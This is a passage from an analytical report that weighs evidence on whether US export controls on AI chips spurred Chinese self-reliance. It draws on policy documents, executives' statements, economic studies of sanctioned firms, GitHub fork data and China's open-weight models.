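Chinese leaders have long wanted their own chips, but the aim of self-reliance in AI as a whole is newer. MERICS calls it a "relatively recent turn" and notes that official documents used to call for international cooperation. In April 2025, the month Washington stopped sales of the H20, Xi urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to mobilise the whole country for an AI industry that controlled its own hardware and software. Xi was addressing his own officials, so the speech is fairly good evidence of his aims.

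The date alone does not establish the cause. DeepSeek had surprised the world three months earlier and made an independent Chinese AI industry look achievable, which might have led a leader to call for one. MERICS treats the controls as a contributing factor, saying they "reinforced" Beijing's view that relying on foreign technology for AI was a danger to national security.

Since then the official language has become more insistent. Chan reads the "extraordinary measures" in the latest five-year plan as a call to break through the American controls. In September 2026 the authorities issued another plan, for electronics manufacturing. Its top priority for the sector's foundations is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Analysts in that state-media article described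 a change from piecemeal repairs to rebuilding the whole industry.

FDD and MERICS disagree less than they appear to, because FDD writes mainly about chips and MERICS about AI. A planner in 2015 could have wanted Chinese chips in Chinese phones without wanting to cut the country's AI developers off from American suppliers. By 2025, after years of controls, Xi wanted Chinese technology at every level.

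### Where the state spends and where companies follow

MERICS's account of Chinese AI treats chips, software frameworks (standard toolkits that developers use to build and train models) and models separately, so readers can check whether the state's money goes to the things Washington can cut off.

| | State support | Exposure to American controls | Use of Chinese versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Heaviest, from national and local funds | High | Low until 2024, then rising fast |
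| Frameworks | Left mainly to Baidu and Huawei, with official backing | Almost none, since the leading ones are open source | Limited |
| Models and applications | Indirect, for example vouchers for renting compute | Indirect, through chips | High |

The vouchers typically cover 20% to 50% of a start-up's computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous city, budgets up to 500 million yuan a year for them, which is tiny compared with the chip fund.

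So most of the money goes to the areas the controls restrict. That fits a defensive motive, but chip factories also cost far more than software, and Beijing was already paying for them in 2014. Its interest in robots is harder to explain as defensive. Chan says AI for machines that act in the physical world is a major priority of the new five-year plan and a key target of a $138 billion state venture fund. American chip rules give China no reason to build humanoid robots. China has strong manufacturers and electronics suppliers, and its leaders want AI to make them stronger. MERICS adds that they see AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States economically and militarily, which goes well beyond protecting China from sanctions.

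Chinese companies can freely use American AI software frameworks but not freely buy American chips, so comparing their choices of frameworks and chips shows whether they respond to export controls or to the government's wishes. Baidu released the first major Chinese framework in 2016, and Huawei opened its own, MindSpore, to outside developers in 2020. Yet most Chinese developers still prefer PyTorch and TensorFlow, which began at American companies. When MERICS searched Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, it found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, even though Huawei develops MindSpore there.

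Chinese companies changed which AI chips they bought. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Chan. In 2024 it still sold more than a million H20s there, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips at lower prices. Chinese buyers therefore preferred an American chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, ten years after Beijing set up its chip fund. Then Washington stopped H20 sales to China, and by the first half of 2026 Nvidia's share had fallen to 34%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in the Global Times article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*.

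The contrast suggests that companies took up Chinese chips mainly because they lost the American ones, since ten years of official encouragement had had little effect. But after 2024 Beijing went beyond encouragement. Its rule on state-funded data centres left some buyers no choice, and it reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from buying the H200. The rule would still count as part of the response to the controls if Beijing adopted it because of them, but not if officials would have adopted it anyway once Huawei's chips were good enough.

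Model developers have begun to plan for Chinese chips from the start. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had products ready to run SenseTime's new model on the day of its release, 17 November 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). Once companies have done that work, they have less reason to return to Nvidia even if Washington lifts the controls. Chen writes for the state newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in showing that the controls do not hurt China.

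### What executives have said, and what they stood to gain

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In July 2024 he told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He would gain if Washington lifted the ban, but the remark is fairly credible because he was speaking in Chinese to a Chinese audience, and admitting a weakness doesn't help a young company attract recruits or customers. FDD uses similar complaints by Chinese founders to argue that the controls work.

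Liang's remark is evidence that the controls hurt, but not that they made him try harder. His ambition appears to be older than the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer owned 100 advanced chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and more than 10,000 by mid-2022, months before the October rules. Liang said the fund bought them because it wanted to run ever larger experiments.

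Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, and Liang both attended Xi's meeting with technology executives on 17 February 2025. Ren told Xi that he had worried about the controls and China's lack of advanced chip production, but that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries. He said he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies in an effort to reach over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

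Ren had reasons to sound confident. He was addressing a leader who wants self-reliance, and Huawei depends on state support and sells replacements for Nvidia's products. According to MERICS, Huawei also has access to up to 70% of SMIC's advanced capacity, so a national campaign for Chinese chips largely benefits Huawei. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group focused on technological competition, told The Cipher Brief that the date was "not credible" for the most advanced chips but might be achievable for older types and for packaging. Ren's figure covers the whole supply chain, so it could prove right even if China still fell short on the chips that train AI models.

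The network is the more useful part of Ren's account. After the United States cut Huawei off from its supplier, TSMC, Huawei organised thousands of other companies to replace that supplier. Until 2019 Huawei had designed its AI chips and TSMC had made them, so Huawei had much less reason to organise such a network before the ban.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang had the largest personal stake. When he resigned on 12 November 2026, he held 3.61% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), a holding worth some $200 billion at Nvidia's peak value. He had pushed for years to keep access to Chinese customers, and Nvidia has called the controls "misguided". He knew those customers well when he warned that the controls would hasten China's independence, but he also wanted to keep them.

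Nvidia's falling share in China supports Huang's forecast less than it seems to, because a company barred from selling its products loses market share whether or not its rivals improve. His forecast depends on Chinese chipmakers producing more than they would have with Nvidia still in the market, and the number of chips they make is a better measure of that than Nvidia's share.

Chinese state media agree with Huang. In *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an editorial published after his resignation, Global Times claimed that years of tighter controls had "accelerated China's efforts" to build a self-sufficient AI industry. But Beijing wants the controls lifted, so it has an obvious reason to tell American readers that they backfire. If it believed that they helped China, it would have little reason to protest against each new round.

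### Whether China was racing for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Many American supporters of the controls think that China is racing to build it first. If China was not racing, the controls were partly aimed at stopping something it was not doing, and they might encourage it to start.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), and again with the independent researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China, that China is not racing the United States to AGI. They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, that China's leaders have not made it a national target, and that the government mainly aims to spread AI through the economy. They find no sign of a state AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They say the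 actual race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

Chan similarly told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He also said that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

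*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds evidence from the plans themselves. Beijing's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed blueprint for using AI, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also not gathered the country's compute in one place, which a serious state project would require. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but the article criticises Anthropic's policy of restricting China, so the funding does not explain its conclusion. However, the article relies partly on Chan and shares an author with Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so these three accounts are not fully independent.

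Chinese laboratories, however, say openly that AGI is their goal. In 2023 Liang described DeepSeek's mission as research toward AGI, and the heads of Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another leading developer, have stated the same goal. Transformer replies that these companies spend a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI alone.

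A company's spending is a poor guide to its motives when it cannot buy what it wants. Chan himself attributes the Chinese focus on efficient models and practical uses partly to a shortage of compute and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on larger training runs would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less money. A laboratory that wants to race but lacks the means may therefore spend like one that does not want to. If Chinese laboratories do want to race, the export controls have held China back from a race for AGI, roughly as their supporters intended.

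Evidence from before October 2022 should distinguish between the two explanations, because most Chinese companies could then buy any chip they could afford. CSIS reports that in mid-2022 only four Chinese companies besides High-Flyer owned at least 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and all four were technology giants. This is weak evidence that China was in no great hurry, because ChatGPT had not yet appeared and few American companies were training models on that scale either.

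The Chinese government and the Chinese laboratories may want different things. Beijing seems to have been running an emergency programme for chips but not for AGI, and Chan compares only the chip effort to the Manhattan Project. This pattern fits the provocation claim better than the view that the state is determined to reach AGI first, since chips are what Washington took away.

American fears of an AI race with China began in 2017, when Beijing published its AI strategy. The strategy was a plan for economic leadership, but some people in American technology and defence circles read it as a threat, and companies soon began citing China when they argued against regulation. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that same year that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and one official later concluded that this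 was a sales pitch.

China could misread the United States in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. It also notes that Washington's approval of H200 chip sales does not look like consistent racing. In the model of a race between a leader and a follower, hostility could still rise in this case. If Beijing doubts that AGI is near, it has little reason to see an American victory as a catastrophe, but it could be persuaded to see it as one.

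There is little evidence so far that the US pursuit of an AI lead has weakened Chinese caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the Washington think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that one Chinese participant complained that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint came from one person, who may have had reasons to blame Washington, but it bears directly on Chinese caution, and official plans and chip budgets do not show that effect.

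## Studies of firms cut off from American technology

Policy documents and executives' remarks show what Chinese leaders wanted, but not what a Chinese company would have done had it kept its American suppliers. Economists estimate this by looking at similar companies that did keep them, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the affected companies changed after a policy took effect, then subtract how much the similar companies changed over the same years. The result is the policy's estimated effect, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

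Researchers have applied the method mainly to a 2007 rule on military goods and to the Entity List. The 2007 rule appears to have made Chinese firms more inventive. Studies of the Entity List consistently find that it hurt the companies on it, but differ on whether it made them more inventive.

### The American rule of 2007

In June 2007 BIS began requiring a licence to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. Small American exporters could rarely trace a customer's links to the army, and many firms avoided any sale that might break the rule.

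*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the changes officials made while drafting the controls to choose a comparison group. A draft from July 2006 covered 77 product codes. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military use, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, and then dropped 18 codes. The study compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 remaining products before 2007 with those that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. It follows both groups to 2013 through customs records, government surveys and patent filings. The controlled goods were mostly electrical equipment, a category that includes semiconductors, and other machinery.

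| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |
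| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. The firms patented more, and most of the extra patents were unrelated to those goods, so the firms were doing more than copying their old imports. Private firms account for the increase, and the sample contains too few state-owned firms to show whether they responded too. This is good evidence for one step of the provocation claim, that companies raise their effort when they lose a supplier.

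The percentages are only approximate because Liu and colleagues transform the patent counts with a function that resembles a logarithm but also works for firms with no patents. As a result, total patenting appears to have risen by less than either of its two parts, which is impossible with plain counts. Simpler measures show more modest increases. The share of firms filing any patent in a given year rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, and the share reporting any research spending rose by 3.6 points.

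Some results also weaken under different methods. When the researchers paired each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patenting remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. Another method, which needs firms with data for every year and so has a much smaller sample, gave estimates of similar size, but the rise in total patenting was no longer significant. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods held up under both methods. Copying does not seem to explain that rise, because since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known abroad, and the number of patents that the authorities later granted also rose.

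Among the Chinese companies that sell to the importers, patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, while other patenting did not change significantly. The increase amounts to 0.07 applications per supplier per year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers in the study, that is some 90 extra applications a year, so the increase is large in proportion but small in absolute terms.

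The way the study identifies suppliers may also exaggerate how inventive they became. The tax records that show who sells to whom begin in 2014, seven years after the rule, and Liu and colleagues treat the suppliers of 2014 as if they had been suppliers all along. A Chinese firm that had learned to make a controlled product by 2014 was more likely to appear in those records than one that had tried and failed. The comparison suppliers were identified the same way, but this probably mattered less for them because their American competitors had stayed in the market.

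The Harvard Business School article *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, March 2026) presented this research as a warning that export controls may backfire. But the 2007 rule covered a broad mix of industrial goods, many of which were probably easier to replace than an advanced AI chip. The chip controls also cover chipmaking tools, so a Chinese company that wants to replace Nvidia's chips may have to replace the machines used to make them too.

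### Chinese companies on the Entity List

Before 2018 the US government never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the Entity List in a year, and since then it has added an average of 140 a year.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, identifies 182 Chinese firms that Washington had listed and that had filed patents. It matches listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Its main estimates cover firms listed between 2013 and 2019. After listing, a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to its matches. The fall was 14.0% when the researchers gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, so the patents listed firms filed were also weaker by this measure.

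The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listing cut those partnerships, and the firms' patenting fell too. Firms without American partners patented no less, and by some estimates they patented more. Cao and colleagues also found smaller losses among the most inventive firms in each industry and in sectors where China was already close to the American frontier.

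The financial damage was much greater. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compares 149 firms that Washington listed with similar unlisted ones. It finds that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% on average. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. The firms used up their cash but survived, and their ability to pay their debts did not change significantly.

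However, the firms' survival is partly a result of how they were sampled. The sample includes only firms that kept reporting their finances for at least three years after being put on the list, so it would leave out any that collapsed sooner. The sample is also small, because MITRE's researchers found enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list.

Other researchers have found more innovation among firms on the same list. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 that link listing to better innovation performance, more intensive research or more patents. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025), a preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng of Peking University, also finds that listed firms raised their research spending and filed more patents, particularly invention patents, which are the more valuable kind.

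Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, studied whole sectors. Firms in sectors that Washington sanctioned did worse, as did firms in downstream sectors, which build on the sanctioned sectors' technology. But firms in upstream sectors, whose technology the sanctioned sectors use, became more productive and produced better inventions.

### Why the studies disagree

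| Study | American measure | Chinese firms | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Product rule of 2007 | Importers and their suppliers | Rose |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Listed firms | Fell |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Listed firms and their suppliers | Rose |
| Han and colleagues | Sanctions, by sector | Firms in sanctioned and downstream sectors | Fell |
| Han and colleagues | Sanctions, by sector | Firms in upstream sectors | Rose |

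Part of the difference probably comes from how much each measure reduced firms' sales. The importers in the 2007 study lost 3.4% of their sales, so they could still afford to look for a way around the problem. A firm that loses more than half its revenue may want to do the same but has far less money. This would explain why importers of controlled products became more inventive while the listed firms in the World Bank study did not. It doesn't explain why studies of the same list reach opposite results.

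Timing may help explain the difference. The World Bank's main estimates stop with firms listed in 2019, whereas the Peking University researchers collected additions to the list up to the end of 2023. If the losses come from broken partnerships with American inventors, they should be smaller for firms with fewer such partners. Cao and colleagues report that since 2012 Chinese inventors have relied less on American partners and worked more with Europeans and with inventors in richer parts of Asia. Firms that Washington listed later may therefore have lost less. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

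Studies also measure innovation differently. A simple count of patents gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major invention, and the number of Chinese patents has been rising fast for reasons largely unrelated to export controls. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022. Adjusting for quality matters, but it cannot resolve the disagreement by itself, because the World Bank researchers found a decline even in the unadjusted count.

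Subsidies make the results harder to interpret. Albertson and colleagues describe research on Russian companies sanctioned after 2014. These companies imported less, but their revenue and capital grew because the state compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans. Meanwhile, other Russian firms found it harder to borrow. Among listed Chinese firms in electronics and computing, revenue fell sharply but assets and debts did not change significantly, which MITRE's researchers think may reflect state support. If Beijing pays a listed company to do more research, the extra research is a response to the listing, but other Chinese companies may pay part of the cost.

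The studies agree more about suppliers. The study of the 2007 rule, the Peking University draft, the World Bank paper and the study of sectors all found gains among firms that supply the targets with goods or ideas. Two of them define suppliers as companies that sell goods, and the other two as fields whose patents the sanctioned firms cite. The World Bank estimate is modest, but this is the firmest result in this literature because four studies found it using different data.

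The result also makes economic sense. Before the controls, a Chinese company with a second-rate component had to compete with an American company that made a better one. Once the American company left, the Chinese one had customers, revenue and a reason to improve. Investors seem to have expected this. In the Peking University draft, share prices of Chinese suppliers rose when Washington listed their customers. The same logic applies to Huawei and its suppliers.

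The downstream losses matter for AI because AI developers use chips. Based on these studies, a restriction on Chinese chipmakers could strengthen the companies that sell them equipment and materials while slowing the companies that depend on their chips.

### Rare earths and the Napoleonic blockade

Users and producers can both respond to being cut off, as a case from outside the American controls shows. In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, during a dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that the cuts encouraged new supply and more innovation in the industries around the world that use rare earths most. China had the lead in this case, and its restriction gave its customers reasons to rely on it less.

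This differs from the World Bank's finding that downstream firms patented less. Rare earths are raw materials, and users can open mines elsewhere or redesign products to need less of them. A company cut off from advanced chips has fewer alternatives, because only a few firms in the world can make them. Restrictions are therefore more likely to backfire quickly when the restricted good has many substitutes.

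The older case is the blockade that cut France off from trade with Britain during the Napoleonic Wars. Juhász (2018), also summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that it encouraged French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on French industry. The blockade kept British competitors out, much as American controls keep Nvidia out of parts of the Chinese market.

The French case supports the provocation claim only in part. The study shows that protection from a stronger rival can build an industry, but a country can do that without overtaking the leader or even keeping pace. France adopted machines that British spinners already used, and mechanised spinning was old enough for others to copy. The leading chipmakers, by contrast, replace their best products every year or two, so a Chinese firm that takes three years to reproduce this year's American chip will still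 be behind.

### The cost to American suppliers

A lead can also shrink because the leader slows down. The American economy has become more exposed to this risk. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that the share of American exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American firms whose Chinese customers Washington had placed on the Entity List or two smaller export-control lists. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as Washington intended. They also dropped other Chinese customers, probably fearing that these might pass on restricted goods. Over the next three years, they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

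When Washington announced a listing, the share prices of the affected suppliers fell by 2.5% more than normal market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The $130 billion is a one-time estimate of the future profits that investors no longer expected, not an annual loss. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that long-term prospects did not change much.

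The effect on American innovation is less clear. The Peking University draft found that patents by American suppliers lost value and attracted fewer citations. Cao and colleagues found no significant change among American firms working in the same fields as the sanctioned Chinese firms, except that those with Chinese research partners filed fewer patents. Both findings could be true if the harm falls on the companies with the closest ties to China and barely affects the rest of the industry. The United States as a whole would then lose much less than the worst-affected firms.

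ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) quantifies the argument that lost sales lead to lost research. It models hypothetical restrictions, and its figures are first-year projections in billions of dollars.

| Scenario | Revenue American chipmakers lose | Research spending they lose | Revenue Chinese chipmakers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on listed firms only | 7.7 | about 1 | 0.9 |
| Loss of 25% of sales to China | 19.2 | about 3 | 2.3 |
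| Loss of 50% of sales to China | 38.4 | about 7 | 4.5 |
| Loss of all sales to China | 76.7 | about 14 | 9.1 |

ITIF estimates that losing the whole Chinese market would cut American chipmakers' research spending, which was $56 billion in 2024, by about a quarter. But the restrictions in force are much narrower than a total loss of that market. The estimate also follows directly from ITIF's assumptions that companies always spend 17.7% of their revenue on research and find no other buyers for the chips they cannot sell in China. If customers elsewhere want more chips than American firms can make, as has often been true of the best AI chips, a firm can redirect its sales and lose little.

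In ITIF's model, Chinese chipmakers pick up only 12% of the lost sales, and South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms take most of the rest. This is because ITIF divides the lost sales according to each country's share of the world market in 2022 and assumes that the United States does not extend its rules to foreign goods made with American technology. The United States does extend them for advanced AI chips, so Chinese firms probably win a larger share of that market than the model implies. Even so, the main effect in the model is a fall in American research spending. If Chinese chipmakers put the same 17.7% of their extra revenue into research, they would spend about $1.6 billion more, while American firms would spend $14 billion less.

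Foreign competitors can also weaken the controls. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese targets replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that non-American companies already selling to them earned more. They cite ASML, which sold more lithography machines to Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted the sales. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, found a similar pattern in trade data. American measures reduced American chip exports, but exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Without allied controls to prevent it, American firms lose sales while China keeps much of its access, which makes it harder for the United States to stay ahead.

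### More patents and a narrower gap

Liu and colleagues conclude that export controls "can unintentionally accelerate the very technological innovation they seek to suppress". Their evidence supports this for inventive activity, but they say they do not know whether the response will last or lead to much higher productivity. They do not judge whether the controls were worth imposing.

Firms can patent more and still become less productive. *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports results from an earlier version of the study of sectors. Here decoupling means that Chinese and American patents cite each other less. A 7.4% increase in decoupling was associated with 13.1% more patenting by Chinese firms one year later. After two to three years the extra patenting had mostly disappeared, productivity was 2.1% lower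 and the firms' market value was 5.2% lower, though the quality of the patents had not fallen. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel", since firms spend money and talent to develop what they could once have bought. These results are correlations and concern decoupling in general, so they do not isolate the effect of sanctions. In a conference paper on Chinese high-tech firms under the export controls, Xiong and Chen similarly argue that patenting surged while economic returns and technical independence remained limited.

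Firm studies also cannot measure the national effect of the policy. Suppose engineers leave a company in the comparison group to join one that has lost its American supplier. A difference-in-differences study would combine the first company's loss with the second's gain and find a large effect, although China has as many engineers as before. Such a study can also understate the effect. If export controls alarm all Chinese technology companies, including those in the comparison group, into doing more research, the study would miss the part of the increase that they share.

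Much of the evidence is also old. The study of the 2007 rule ends in 2013, and the World Bank's main estimates rest on firms listed by 2019. MITRE's data run to 2024, but they cover finances, and its researchers say that their results do not cover controls on products such as AI chips. None of the studies measures how many advanced chips Chinese factories make or how well Chinese AI models perform. Controls probably raise effort somewhere in the Chinese supply chain, but the studies don't show whether the extra effort outweighs the loss of American technology. A Chinese toolmaker could gain dozens of new patents while its customer makes fewer chips, if the customer has to use a Chinese machine that makes 60 chips an hour instead of an American one that makes 100.

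## Traces in research papers, patents and open-source code

AI researchers leave a dated public record of their work. They post papers as soon as they finish them, and GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, logs each copy a developer makes of someone else's project. If American controls changed what Chinese researchers do, these records may show when.

Paper counts alone are weak evidence on whether pursuing an AI lead provokes rivals. The South China Morning Post, citing ITIF, reported that China led the world in AI publications between 2017 and 2022, so its lead is older than the chip rules. Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* reports that Chinese institutions produced 34% of the world's articles on chip design and manufacture between 2018 and 2023, against 15% for American ones. A six-year total cannot show whether the Chinese share rose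 after any particular measure, although the headline suggests a link to the trade war.

### Copies of code around four American announcements

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, count how often developers "forked" projects on GitHub, which means copying a project into their own account to use or change it. They compare each week in the five weeks around each of four American policy events with the week just before the event. In the table, this window is taken to be five weeks on each side of the event.

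| Event | Window | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act, 9 August 2022 | 5 July to 13 September 2022 | Release of the open image generator Stable Diffusion; Nvidia disclosed the first ban on its best AI chips |
| First broad chip rules, 7 October 2022 | 2 September to 11 November 2022 | China's National Day holiday |
| Wider chip rules, 17 October 2023 | 12 September to 21 November 2023 | New models from Mistral, a French company, and OpenAI |
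| Further round, 2 December 2024 | 28 October 2024 to 6 January 2025 | New models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek |

Across the four windows, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study links to China and by 0.012 among those it links to the United States. That is about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, compared with one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also track projects unrelated to language models to check whether Chinese activity on GitHub was rising overall.

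The study estimates where developers are from the time of day they fork a repository, counting forks logged up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, its Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole working day in India and nearly all of Europe's. In that case, some of the rise it attributes to China could have come from India or Europe.

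The holiday may also matter. The comparison week ran from 30 September to 6 October 2022, when most of China was on holiday, so forks would have risen afterwards whatever Washington did. Comparing with other kinds of project removes this effect only if the holiday reduced both kinds of forking by the same number, and the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, almost three weeks after the October window closed, so it cannot explain a rise within that window. But by the later two events it had drawn developers everywhere to language models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, which gave Chinese developers a reason unrelated to chips to want open models. New releases also prompt people to copy code, and several came out during each of the later two windows.

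Another overlap probably makes the October response look smaller than it was. The United States first banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in August 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite U.S. sanctions, researchers in China can still access high-end Nvidia GPUs*, so Chinese developers knew weeks before October that they were losing access. The August event was a separate measure, mainly a subsidy for American chip factories, and any reaction to it in the data is mixed with reactions to the ban.

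### Research on saving compute

Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for work on saving compute, such as compressing models, training them with less computation and running them on phones. Measured from the third quarter of 2022, the Chinese count rose relative to the American one. They interpret this as a change in what Chinese researchers emphasised.

But they plot the difference between two counts, and that difference can grow even if neither country changes its emphasis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country writes 1,000 AI papers a quarter and devotes 10% of them to saving compute, so the difference is zero. If China later writes 3,000 and the United States 2,000, both still at 10%, the counts are 300 and 200 and the difference is 100. China's output of AI papers did grow quickly in these years.

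The series also begins in early 2022, so there are only two quarters of data from which to judge whether the rise started before the controls. And the search terms include methods for adapting a large model to a new task with little computation, which researchers in many countries took up once there were large models to adapt. Faster growth in Chinese AI research would explain the evidence about as well as a turn towards efficiency under pressure.

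### No study isolates the 2022 rules

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of the 2022 chip rules on Chinese AI research. Jin and colleagues pool four events, and *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines US-China tensions and international research in general. Such a study would be hard to design because the rules applied to the whole country at once, leaving no similar Chinese laboratories with full access, and because ChatGPT made the most chip-intensive research fashionable. A study could compare compute-hungry and compute-light fields in China with the same fields in a country such as Germany, which could still buy the chips.

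Less direct evidence suggests the rules did limited damage to ordinary academic work. In *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science*, Science|Business expected them to hit Chinese AI researchers first. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the chips that researchers reported using in 13,921 papers at three leading language-AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for computing power in their year, the highest share of any country.

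This is less surprising because most of these papers need little hardware. In 2025 the median paper's largest reported setup was equivalent to four A100s, which a university could have bought before the ban. Some researchers also used newer chips. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese papers described experiments on small numbers of banned H100s.

Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of chips, and a paper with a Chinese author may have used an American partner's computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have led Chinese owners to disclose less about their machines, especially if they had installed smuggled chips. The study of conference papers provides almost no evidence about companies that train leading models on thousands of chips, where a shortage would matter most.

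### The controls and China's open-weight models

The controls could give Chinese companies two reasons to publish their models' weights. A developer with too few chips cannot serve every user, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware. Open models also protect users who fear losing access to foreign technology, because nobody can withdraw a model that those users have already downloaded. Jin and colleagues emphasise this second reason and compare it with Huawei's development of an open operating system after it lost access to parts of Google's Android.

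Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the 2022 US export controls as a catalyst for the Chinese industry they were meant to stall. Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing open models, so it benefits when they spread.

Beijing began supporting open innovation before the controls on advanced chips. The Internet Plus strategy of 2015 encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan for 2021–25 made open source part of the national digital strategy. Jin and colleagues say that both governments were promoting open-source AI before those controls.

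A company that is behind also has commercial reasons to give its model away. Doing so attracts developers who might otherwise build on a rival's product, and they improve the model for free. Jin and colleagues compared official open releases with versions that outsiders had adapted from them, 1,981 models in all. In every size class, the best adapted versions matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among small models. The outsiders pay for their own compute, which especially helps a company with few chips. But a chip shortage is not necessary for a company to release its models openly, since Meta published its Llama models without facing any export controls.

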